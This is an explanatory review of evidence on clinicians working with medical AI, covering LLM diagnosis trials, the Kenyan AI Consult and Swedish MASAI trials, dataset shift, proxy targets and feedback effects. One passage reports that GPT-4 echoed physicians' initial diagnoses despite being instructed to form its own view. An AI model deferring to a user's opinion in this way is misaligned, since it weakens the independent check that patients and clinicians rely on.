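The physicians came much closer to the AI than those in Goh's trial, but they did not outperform it. The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they performed equally well because the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh's trial to their design. This is plausible, but no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4, and its participants had more experience with such tools than Goh's. As in the dermatology study, part of the AI-second group's gain may also have come from reconsidering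 its answers.

Whether the AI or the physician went first made no significant difference to the overall score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for a patient, physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). When the AI went second, their scores on these parts rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Having clinicians answer first may reduce anchoring on the AI's answer, but this result suggests it may also lower their scores on diagnosis and next steps.

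Everett and colleagues also found anchoring in the opposite direction. GPT-4 tended to repeat what the physician had written, even though it was instructed to form its own opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, and 3% when it had not. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to expose a mistake, because the model may repeat some of the clinician's errors that it would otherwise have avoided.

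#### Pooled evidence

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for peer-reviewed comparisons of clinicians with and without LLMs and found only ten up to June 2025. Two reported diagnostic or interpretive accuracy in a form they could pool. The pooled estimate was a 59% relative improvement, but its confidence interval ran from a 92% reduction to a more than thirtyfold increase, which makes the estimate useless as a guide.

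Two studies with composite scores for diagnosis and management showed a clearer average gain of 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new study's result, ran from −32 to +41 points. LLMs helped in both studies, but two studies are too few to predict the effect in a particular hospital. LLMs did not save time overall. They improved the quality of documentation, although about 26% to 36% of it still had factual errors. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using AI did not always do better than the AI.

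Studies of other kinds of medical AI have had similar results. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI helped clinicians but that the combination rarely made full use of the strengths of both. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI output together than when they had to answer before seeing the output. A later trial by Goh's group, which Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Consilium*, tested treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. Physicians scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer, and again they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

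### Treatment failure in Kenyan clinics

A higher score on a vignette does not establish that patients benefit. Only 5 of the 11 studies in a 2026 review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, measured any patient-level outcome.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check notes as the officer typed them, and showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for minor issues and red for critical ones. The officer could accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

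The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

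The raw treatment failure rates slightly favour the officers without AI, but the adjusted result favours those with it, probably because the split of patients between the two groups varied by clinic. At one clinic, 585 of the 675 patients saw an officer without the tool, and at another, 1,088 of 1,489 saw one who had it. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison is misleading and adjustment is appropriate. Still, the benefit appears only after adjustment and is not statistically significant, so it is a weak reason to expect fewer treatment failures.

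The trial rules out a large effect more convincingly than a small one. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic because most patients in primary care recover anyway. A tool that prevented a quarter of all failures would prevent only about 5 failures per 1,000 patients.

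The officers' notes improved much more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with AI Consult had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to the same network, had linked a very similar tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Yet in the trial, officers with AI Consult were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or at diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition. The interface let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the notes may have improved without any improvement in care.

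#### Red alerts that clinicians ignored

The trial also examined how clinicians respond to AI with real patients, which few studies have done. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of the AI's responses definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

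Overreliance can explain only a small part of this. Even if the 716 unjustified responses included all 195 cases of full compliance and all 42 cases of unsafe advice, there would still be 479 in which an officer did not fully follow acceptable advice. In terms of the worked example, the officers adopted too little correct advice.

However, the panel judged the decisions from records. An officer may have known, but not written down, that a patient could not afford a test or had already tried a drug. If this happened often, the 71.6% figure overstates how many responses were mistakes.

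### Interval cancers in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a different division of labour. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this standard practice or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read low-risk mammograms, and two read high-risk ones.

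The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that appears after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference of 11 cancers could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the confidence interval's upper limit, 18% worse, just meets that standard.

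Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the control group, with about the same rate of false positives. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This improvement in detection probably overstates the benefit to patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared during the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have appeared later or perhaps never, and some women may have had treatment they did not need. Future screening rounds should help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis.

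According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in the MASAI trial did 44% less reading, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. The trial shows that a programme can drop the second human reader for low-risk mammograms without a large increase in interval cancers. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test screening without radiologists. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing them.

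### The dispute over full automation

People who want to fully automate some medical tasks argue that human review is often nominal, and that it can do harm when it isn't. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a version of this argument that covers history taking, diagnosis, test selection, guideline-based prescribing and chronic disease management. According to this version, clinicians are unreliable judges of when to trust a model, experts are especially reluctant to accept advice from algorithms, and regular use of AI may weaken the skills needed to supervise it.

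The vignette trials support part of this. In the worked example, a clinician who signed every output without reading it would be right in 900 cases, 51 more than one who thought about each case. Better models would widen this gap. If the model were right in 95% of cases and the reliance rates stayed the same, the clinician and model together would be right in 871 cases, 79 fewer than the model alone. This matters because Goh's and Everett's trials used versions of GPT-4, and newer models are considerably stronger.

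Vignettes give the model an advantage, however. In Goh's trial, the history, examination and test results were already written up, and the researchers had left out extremely rare conditions. Neither trial tested whether an AI could take a history, although this is one of the five tasks in the argument for automation. In Kenya, the AI received only what a clinical officer had asked the patient and typed in, so removing the officer would have removed both the AI's source of information and the person reviewing its output.

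Defenders of human review reply that clinicians supply context the model lacks, notice unusual cases and bear responsibility for the result. The best evidence on context comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), in which an LLM reviewed the medicines of real British patients. It flagged every patient who had a problem, and wrongly flagged about 17% of those who did not. But it identified all the problems and the right response to them in only 46.9% of patients. Most failures came from applying guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, expressing too much confidence when the facts were uncertain, or making mistakes about how the health service works, rather than from gaps in its information about the medicines.

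A pharmacist or general practitioner might have caught many of these errors, but the study did not test whether one would have done so while reviewing the LLM's answers on a busy day. The physicians in the vignette trials couldn't use extra context to catch errors, because everything they knew about the patient was also in the text given to the AI. Those trials therefore can't refute the argument from context, and the trials in Kenya and Sweden can't confirm it because neither had a group that relied on AI alone.

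There is less evidence on unusual cases. *Human-AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a study by Lam and colleagues (2025) in which physicians' input improved generative AI's diagnoses in complex cases. This is encouraging, but a model may need help with a complex case because information is missing, not because the disease is rare. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2026), a narrative review by Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that AI with human oversight outperforms both clinicians and fully automated systems. The review pooled no results and excluded studies that dealt only with full automation, so the analyses by Vaccaro and by Wang deserve more weight.

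Apart from any legal duty of oversight, a hospital may keep a clinician in the loop so that someone is responsible for the decision. A patient harmed by a decision may want an explanation and an apology from someone who could have decided otherwise, and a model's accuracy cannot replace that. But being responsible does not make a reviewer more accurate. If the clinician has no real chance to disagree with the model, the hospital has arranged for someone to take the blame without reducing the number of mistakes.

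The trials do not support one answer for all of medicine. The case for less clinician review is strongest for a narrow task in which the model has all the information the clinician would have and later events reveal its mistakes, as in the first reading of a mammogram. The case is much weaker for a medication review, which may depend on an unrecorded conversation.

### What different forms of review can catch

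"Keeping a human in the loop" can mean several arrangements, and they catch different errors.

| Form of involvement | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews every case | Mistakes visible in one patient, including those caused by missing context | Plausible mistakes, and small errors that show up only across many patients |
| A clinician reviews selected cases | Mistakes in the cases the selection rule sends for review | Confident mistakes in cases that nobody reviews |
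| Experts audit a sample afterwards | Frequent or systematic mistakes, including clinicians' poor responses to good advice | Rare mistakes, and harm that occurs before the audit |
| A person or board can suspend the tool | Continuing harm from a fault that someone has reported | Any fault that nobody has noticed |

Having clinicians review only selected cases can lead to more correct decisions than having them review every case. Suppose the earlier model, which is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, can identify the 200 cases in which it is least certain, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The hospital accepts the other 800 outputs without review, and 760 of them are right. The clinician reviews the uncertain 200, with the same 70% accuracy and reliance rates as before, and is right in about 152, compared with 140 for the model. The total is about 912 correct decisions, compared with 900 for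 the model alone and 849 for full review, and the clinician reviews only a fifth of the cases.

This works because the model is right in only 70% of the selected cases, below the 81% at which the clinician's review stops helping. The calculation assumes that the clinician is as accurate on these cases as on any others. If the clinician were right in only half of them, the total would be about 894, slightly worse than no review. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate the model and the clinician each are on the selected cases, which can't be read from overall accuracy figures. The 40 errors among the 800 unreviewed outputs would also reach patients, and if some were dangerous, a higher total might not justify selective review.

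Auditors can look for such errors if they include unreviewed cases. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Measuring the rate well or comparing groups of patients would take a much larger sample. The choice of cases also limits which errors an audit can find. The Kenyan panel's safety review covered red alerts, so it provided much information about false alarms and ignored advice but could not show how often AI Consult gave a green light to a dangerous plan.

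The trial in Kenya also had an independent safety board, which reviewed results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Ordinary clinics rarely have such a board. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of how hospitals oversee AI after development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, and increasingly recommended plans for responding to incidents and withdrawing a tool if necessary. But the paper found little evidence from routine care and no agreed thresholds for action. A board with the power to switch off a model needs to know what level of harm or error would require it to act.

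## Why can an accurate model stop being meaningful in practice?

The calculations so far hold only if a model stays as accurate as it was when its developers tested it. But test accuracy depends on more than the software. It also depends on which patients were in the test, how the hospital recorded their details and what treatment they received. If any of these differ in daily use, the same output can mean something else, even though nobody has changed the program.

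### Rarer disease, more false alarms

The positive predictive value of an alert falls when the condition is rarer, as the earlier sepsis example showed. Bayes' rule explains why. It converts the probability of an alert in patients with the condition into the probability of the condition in patients with an alert. The vertical bar means "given":

P(condition | alert) = P(alert | condition) × P(condition) ÷ P(alert)

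On the right, P(alert | condition) is the sensitivity and P(condition) is the prevalence. Some alerts come from patients who have the condition and some from patients who don't, so:

P(alert) = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Substituting this into Bayes' rule gives the formula used earlier. For a model like that sepsis score, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the results at two other prevalences are:

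- One patient in ten has the condition: 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09) = 47%
- One patient in fifty has the condition: 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098) = 14%

An alert from this model multiplies the odds of disease by eight (0.80 ÷ 0.10) in both places. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49. The odds after an alert are lower on the second ward because patients there were much less likely to be ill before it.

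Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested a system that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Among 193 primary-care patients, it flagged 17, including the only two with severe disease. Its positive predictive value was therefore only 12%, even though it correctly cleared 176 of the other 191 patients (92%). For half its alerts to be right, it would have had to clear 189 of those 191. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) also reports a high proportion of false positives, and notes that acceptable performance depends on prevalence.

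The same software's alerts can be mostly right at one hospital and mostly wrong at another. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial program on the chest X-rays of 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, always at the manufacturer's threshold. Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, was visible in 4.3% of patients at one hospital and in 26% to 33% at the others. The share of effusion alerts that were correct (the positive predictive value) ranged from 14%, at the hospital where effusions were rarest, to 89%.

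Prevalence explains most of this spread. If the program's sensitivity and specificity had matched its overall figures (84% and 87%) at every hospital, the predictive value would still have ranged from about 23% to 76%. The rest came from differences in sensitivity and specificity, which are treated as fixed in Bayes' rule but vary with the patients and the equipment. The hospital with the lowest predictive value had only 13 patients with effusions, so the program's sensitivity there is uncertain. All 940 patients had also had a CT scan, which doctors tend to order when they suspect something. Effusions would probably be rarer among everyone who has a chest X-ray, so a larger share of the alerts would be false.

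A model can even learn the difference in prevalence between hospitals and use it as a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on X-rays from two American hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% of those from the other. The area under the curve was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

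The first figure was inflated because a network could tell from the image alone, almost without error, which of the two hospitals had taken it. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an area under the curve of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the model on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital was no help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733. When they trained it on data in which the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, its performance no longer dropped significantly in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of any drop there is uncertain.

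Models often lose accuracy on new data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in area under the curve. In skin imaging, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 competition fell from 82.0% to 58.8% balanced accuracy on images chosen to reflect the variety seen in clinics. It had particular trouble with diagnoses missing from its training data.

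### Changes in patients, equipment and records

The data can also become unfamiliar to a model even at the hospital where it was built. Researchers use the term *dataset shift* for any mismatch between training data and current data, and they usually distinguish three kinds. In the table, *x* is the information the model receives and *y* is the outcome it predicts.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
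|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients, P(x) | The risk for a given kind of patient, P(y \| x) | A city hospital takes over rural practices |
| Prevalence shift | How common the condition is, P(y) | How the condition appears in the data, P(x \| y) | Influenza spreads in winter |
| Concept shift | The risk for a given kind of patient, P(y \| x) | Often the mix of patients | Vaccination makes COVID-19 less deadly for patients of the same age and health |

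The vaccination example comes from *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022), which warns that a model trained before vaccines were available would dangerously overestimate the risk of death. Terms for this problem are not standardised. That review classes the example as "data shift", while other researchers use "concept drift" for any effect of changing data on performance.

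Knowing where a shift came from is often more useful to a hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes into technology, population and setting, and behaviour. A more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, changes what a detectable level means. Switching to a new edition of diagnosis codes can make a model inaccurate because the definitions differ. When American hospitals began to receive different payments for sepsis than for other causes of death, they recorded more sepsis, so a model that uses diagnosis codes would have found more of it whether or not more patients were infected. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a sepsis alert because the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial infection.

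Such changes often damage a model's calibration but leave its ranking of patients intact. Suppose a model correctly gives one group of patients a 20% risk of a heart attack and another group 10%. Then most of them start taking statins, which halve the risk in both groups. The first group still has twice the risk of the second, so the area under the curve hardly changes, but every prediction is now twice as high as it should be. A clinic that offers further treatment above a 15% predicted risk would be treating people whose real risk is about 10%. Finlayson and colleagues list statin use as a cause of miscalibration in cardiovascular models.

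A simulation from Western Australia shows the same pattern over six years. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict at triage which patients would be admitted. They then applied it to 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The area under the curve was 0.860 in the training period and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so anyone monitoring only that figure would have thought the model was improving.

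The model's calibration was getting worse. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk after grouping patients by prediction, rose from 0.012 to 0.047. The forecast of beds needed each day, which is the sum of all patients' predicted risks, went from almost exactly right on average to off by 7.42 beds. With about 208 patients a day, that is an error of less than 4 percentage points per patient, which is hard to notice in a single prediction but adds up across patients when the errors are in the same direction.

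The model's near-perfect bed forecast in 2016 and 2017 exaggerates the decline, because models usually fit the period they were trained on well. A fairer comparison is with the same model retrained every six months, which reduced the average bed error to 4.02 and the calibration error to 0.026. Retraining every three months did no better. The bed error still grew over the years, perhaps because each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes carried little weight. The worst quarter coincided with the state's first large wave of COVID-19.

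Drift sometimes weakens a model's ability to rank patients by risk. In *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* (2022), drift lowered the area under the curve from 0.86 to 0.70 for a model of acute kidney injury, but by at most 0.03 for models that predicted readmission to intensive care. A hospital therefore can't assume that it will detect one kind of error by watching for the other.

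In imaging, a model's performance can depend on the equipment, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) found. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found that image-processing versions and settings varied across 498 British machines and that software versions changed over time, but it did not measure the effect on AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 older mammograms from five screening services. When researchers then ran it at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect care, they found a shift in the data and had to reset the threshold.

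Senders, Harary and colleagues (2018) argued in *Information-Based Medicine in Glioma Patients* that models, unlike drugs, may need occasional revalidation. Antibiotics are an exception, since bacteria become resistant to them, but the general point is sound. A drug acts on human biology, which changes slowly, while a model also depends on a hospital's record-keeping, which can change with a software update.

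### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Some models are misleading from the first day, although the patients and the records are the same as in the training data. The best-known example is the pneumonia model described earlier, which rated asthma as protective because the hospitals usually gave such patients intensive care. Nothing was wrong with its arithmetic, but it estimated a different quantity from the one the decision required:

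- What the data contained: P(death | asthma, usual care)
- What the decision required: P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

More data of the same kind would only have made the estimate of the first quantity more precise. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the mistake either. The asthma patients in the test had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as high risk would have scored worse.

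*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the original researchers rejected their most accurate models in the 1990s. These were neural networks, which on one dataset had an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can read. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they could have corrected, but they could not tell what else was wrong. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have done well because doctors treated them aggressively, and a network might then have recommended sending them home.

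Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could see the weight and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer readable method to the pneumonia data and found the asthma pattern again. The new model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The team suspected the same cause, because these patients may also get earlier and more extensive care.

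After reading the model and finding the problem, someone still has to choose the right weight for asthma. The data can't determine it because they include too few comparable patients whom doctors treated at home. Setting the weight to zero treats asthma as harmless, which may still be too optimistic. A clinician's estimate is probably better, though still uncertain.

Whether the unrepaired model is accurate depends on what someone wants to use it for. In the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) described it as correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the care they actually get.

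In other cases, developers choose a convenient substitute for what they want to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra support. The program was supposed to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

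Better cost predictions would not have helped. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors easily and has care costing $10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and has care costing $7,000. A model that predicted both costs perfectly would still rank the first patient higher. If extra help starts at $9,000, the second patient has to get sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

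The remedy is to predict something closer to what matters. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a model that read knee X-rays. When researchers trained it to predict patients' reported pain instead of the arthritis severity radiologists saw, racial disparities in the assessment disappeared. Reported pain is a suitable target for deciding who needs relief, but it might be a poor one for a surgeon who needs to know the state of the joint. Choosing the target is a clinical judgement. An accuracy score cannot reveal a bad choice because it measures agreement with whatever target the developers picked.

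### Treatment that makes a good model look wrong

Clinicians use predictions in order to change what happens. If they succeed, the prediction turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Clinicians treat all 100 and prevent 30 from deteriorating. Only 20 then deteriorate, so the model's alerts appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 50%. Of the 80 apparent false alarms, 30 were for patients the model helped to protect. A hospital that switched the model off because of its apparently poor record would lose that benefit.

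The hospital can't tell this success from a failure by the 20% figure alone. The figure could also mean that the clinicians' treatment did nothing and that this year's patients were healthier than those in the training data. To find out, the hospital would need to know what happens to similar patients when nobody acts on an alert.

Retraining on these misleading records can make the model worse. Suppose the flagged patients share a pattern of blood results that carries a 50% risk of deterioration without early treatment. Once the model is in use, the recorded risk for this pattern falls to 20%, because clinicians have been treating it early. A model retrained on those records learns the lower figure. If the hospital's threshold for an alert is 30%, the alerts stop, clinicians no longer treat these patients early, and their risk returns to 50%. This is the same as the asthma problem, except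 that here the model's own alerts prompted the treatment that lowered the recorded risk.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 critical care admissions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked, then measured the models' specificity with sensitivity held at 90%.

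| Simulated situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a model that predicts death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models together | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

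Specificity falls because patients saved by treatment appear in the new training data as people who were never in danger. The retrained model is then worse at separating dangerous cases from harmless ones, so it has to flag more harmless cases to catch the same share of dangerous ones. For a large hospital, building a new model on records that another department's model has already altered is more worrying than retraining, because the team may not know the records were altered. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that using models to adjust care can change the conditions on which they were trained.

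The ranges are wide because of the assumptions Vaid and colleagues used in the simulation. Real hospitals seldom know how often clinicians follow a model or how much good it does, so the simulation shows that retraining can do harm but not how much harm to expect.

Retraining helped in the study from Western Australia, but Williams and colleagues worked with old records, and nobody had acted on their model's predictions. Retraining could therefore pick up real changes in the patients without also picking up the model's own effects. When a hospital uses a model in care, its data reflect both. Before retraining, the hospital needs to know which patients the model flagged and what clinicians did for them, and this information may not be in the data that developers usually receive.

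### Predictions that make themselves come true

The opposite problem occurs when clinicians reserve a treatment for patients who are expected to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withheld it from the patients who would have benefited.

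To illustrate what happens to the model's score, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone gets radiotherapy | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.71 |

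Twenty more patients have died, and the model appears to have become more accurate. It predicted that people with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and the hospital's new policy made that outcome more likely. In numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the area under the curve could rise by more than 0.1 in harmful cases like this one, even without extreme treatment effects.

A rising score can be a good or a bad sign, depending on what the hospital did before and whom it now treats. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked this out for a simple case, in which the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

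| Earlier practice | Patients now treated | If the area under the curve rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Those with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Those with a poor outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration is also an unreliable guide, because a model that stays well calibrated may be useless. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same simple case, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to outcomes. If it had changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes, the observed risks would have moved away from the predicted ones. For the 100 flagged patients, for example, the model predicted a risk of 50%, and the clinicians reduced it to 20%.

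These results apply less directly to real hospitals. Clinicians rarely treated everyone or no one before a model arrived, and the patients may change at the same time as the treatment, so a hospital can't simply look up its own figures in the table. The proof also concerns models that predict outcomes under past practice. A model that predicts outcomes with and without a particular treatment avoids much of this problem, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that developers consider building such models.

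They give no example of a real model that has harmed patients in this way, but the conditions for it exist. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they assume more treatment would be futile. If that assumption is wrong for some of these patients, their deaths will appear to confirm the score.

### What a clinician could notice

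Frequent false alarms are the easiest of these failures to notice. A nurse on a ward where 14% of alerts are correct sees about six false alerts for every true one, and will probably start to distrust the tool within days. A fall in sensitivity is much harder to notice, because the patients the model misses don't trigger an alert.

Clinicians are also well placed to notice sudden changes. They may hear about a new blood test or note template before the people who maintain the model. Finlayson and colleagues ask them to report such changes, as well as patients unlike those their service usually treats and any model that behaves differently after a software update. They also ask clinicians to speak up when a prediction differs from their own judgement. This advice is sensible, but the experiments on overreliance suggest that many clinicians will change their judgement to match the model instead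 of reporting the disagreement.

Gradual miscalibration is very hard to notice when treating individual patients. Suppose a model assigns patients a 20% risk when the true risk has fallen to 10%. A physician who remembered 50 such patients would expect 10 of them to have had the event, and would typically find 5. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, there would be 5 or fewer events about one time in twenty by chance, so the physician would have reason to suspect the model but no proof, and few physicians keep count. People who work with totals are the most likely to notice. In the Australian example, a bed manager who was wrong by seven beds day after day would know that something had changed, although no triage nurse could have seen it in a single patient.

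Someone who knows the disease can sometimes see that a model has the wrong target. A physician would be startled to see asthma listed as a reason for a low risk of death from pneumonia, but might accept a low score that came without reasons. No one could have seen the racial bias in the cost-based program from a single case. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the health of Black and White patients who had the same score.

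Feedback effects are the hardest to detect because clinicians' experience is misleading. An alert looks like a false alarm when it prompts early treatment that prevents the deterioration, and a prediction of death looks right when it leads a hospital to withhold effective treatment and the patient dies. Pooling thousands of cases does not correct these impressions if the model guided treatment in all of them. Hospitals could compare outcomes before and after they introduced the model, but other things change over the same period, as they did at the Polish endoscopy clinics. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it.

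## What have follow-up studies found?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography has one of the longest records of follow-up because it came into wide use long before today's AI tools. The software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, although there was little evidence that it made them more accurate.

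### Computer marks on mammograms

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption and positive predictive value fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. About 31 women had a suspicious mammogram for each one who had cancer, up from about 24. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that biopsies increased by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change. Sensitivity rose, but not significantly, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

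Only seven clinics in the earlier study had adopted CAD, and their radiologists were still learning to use it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered a later period, 2003 to 2009, and compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result.

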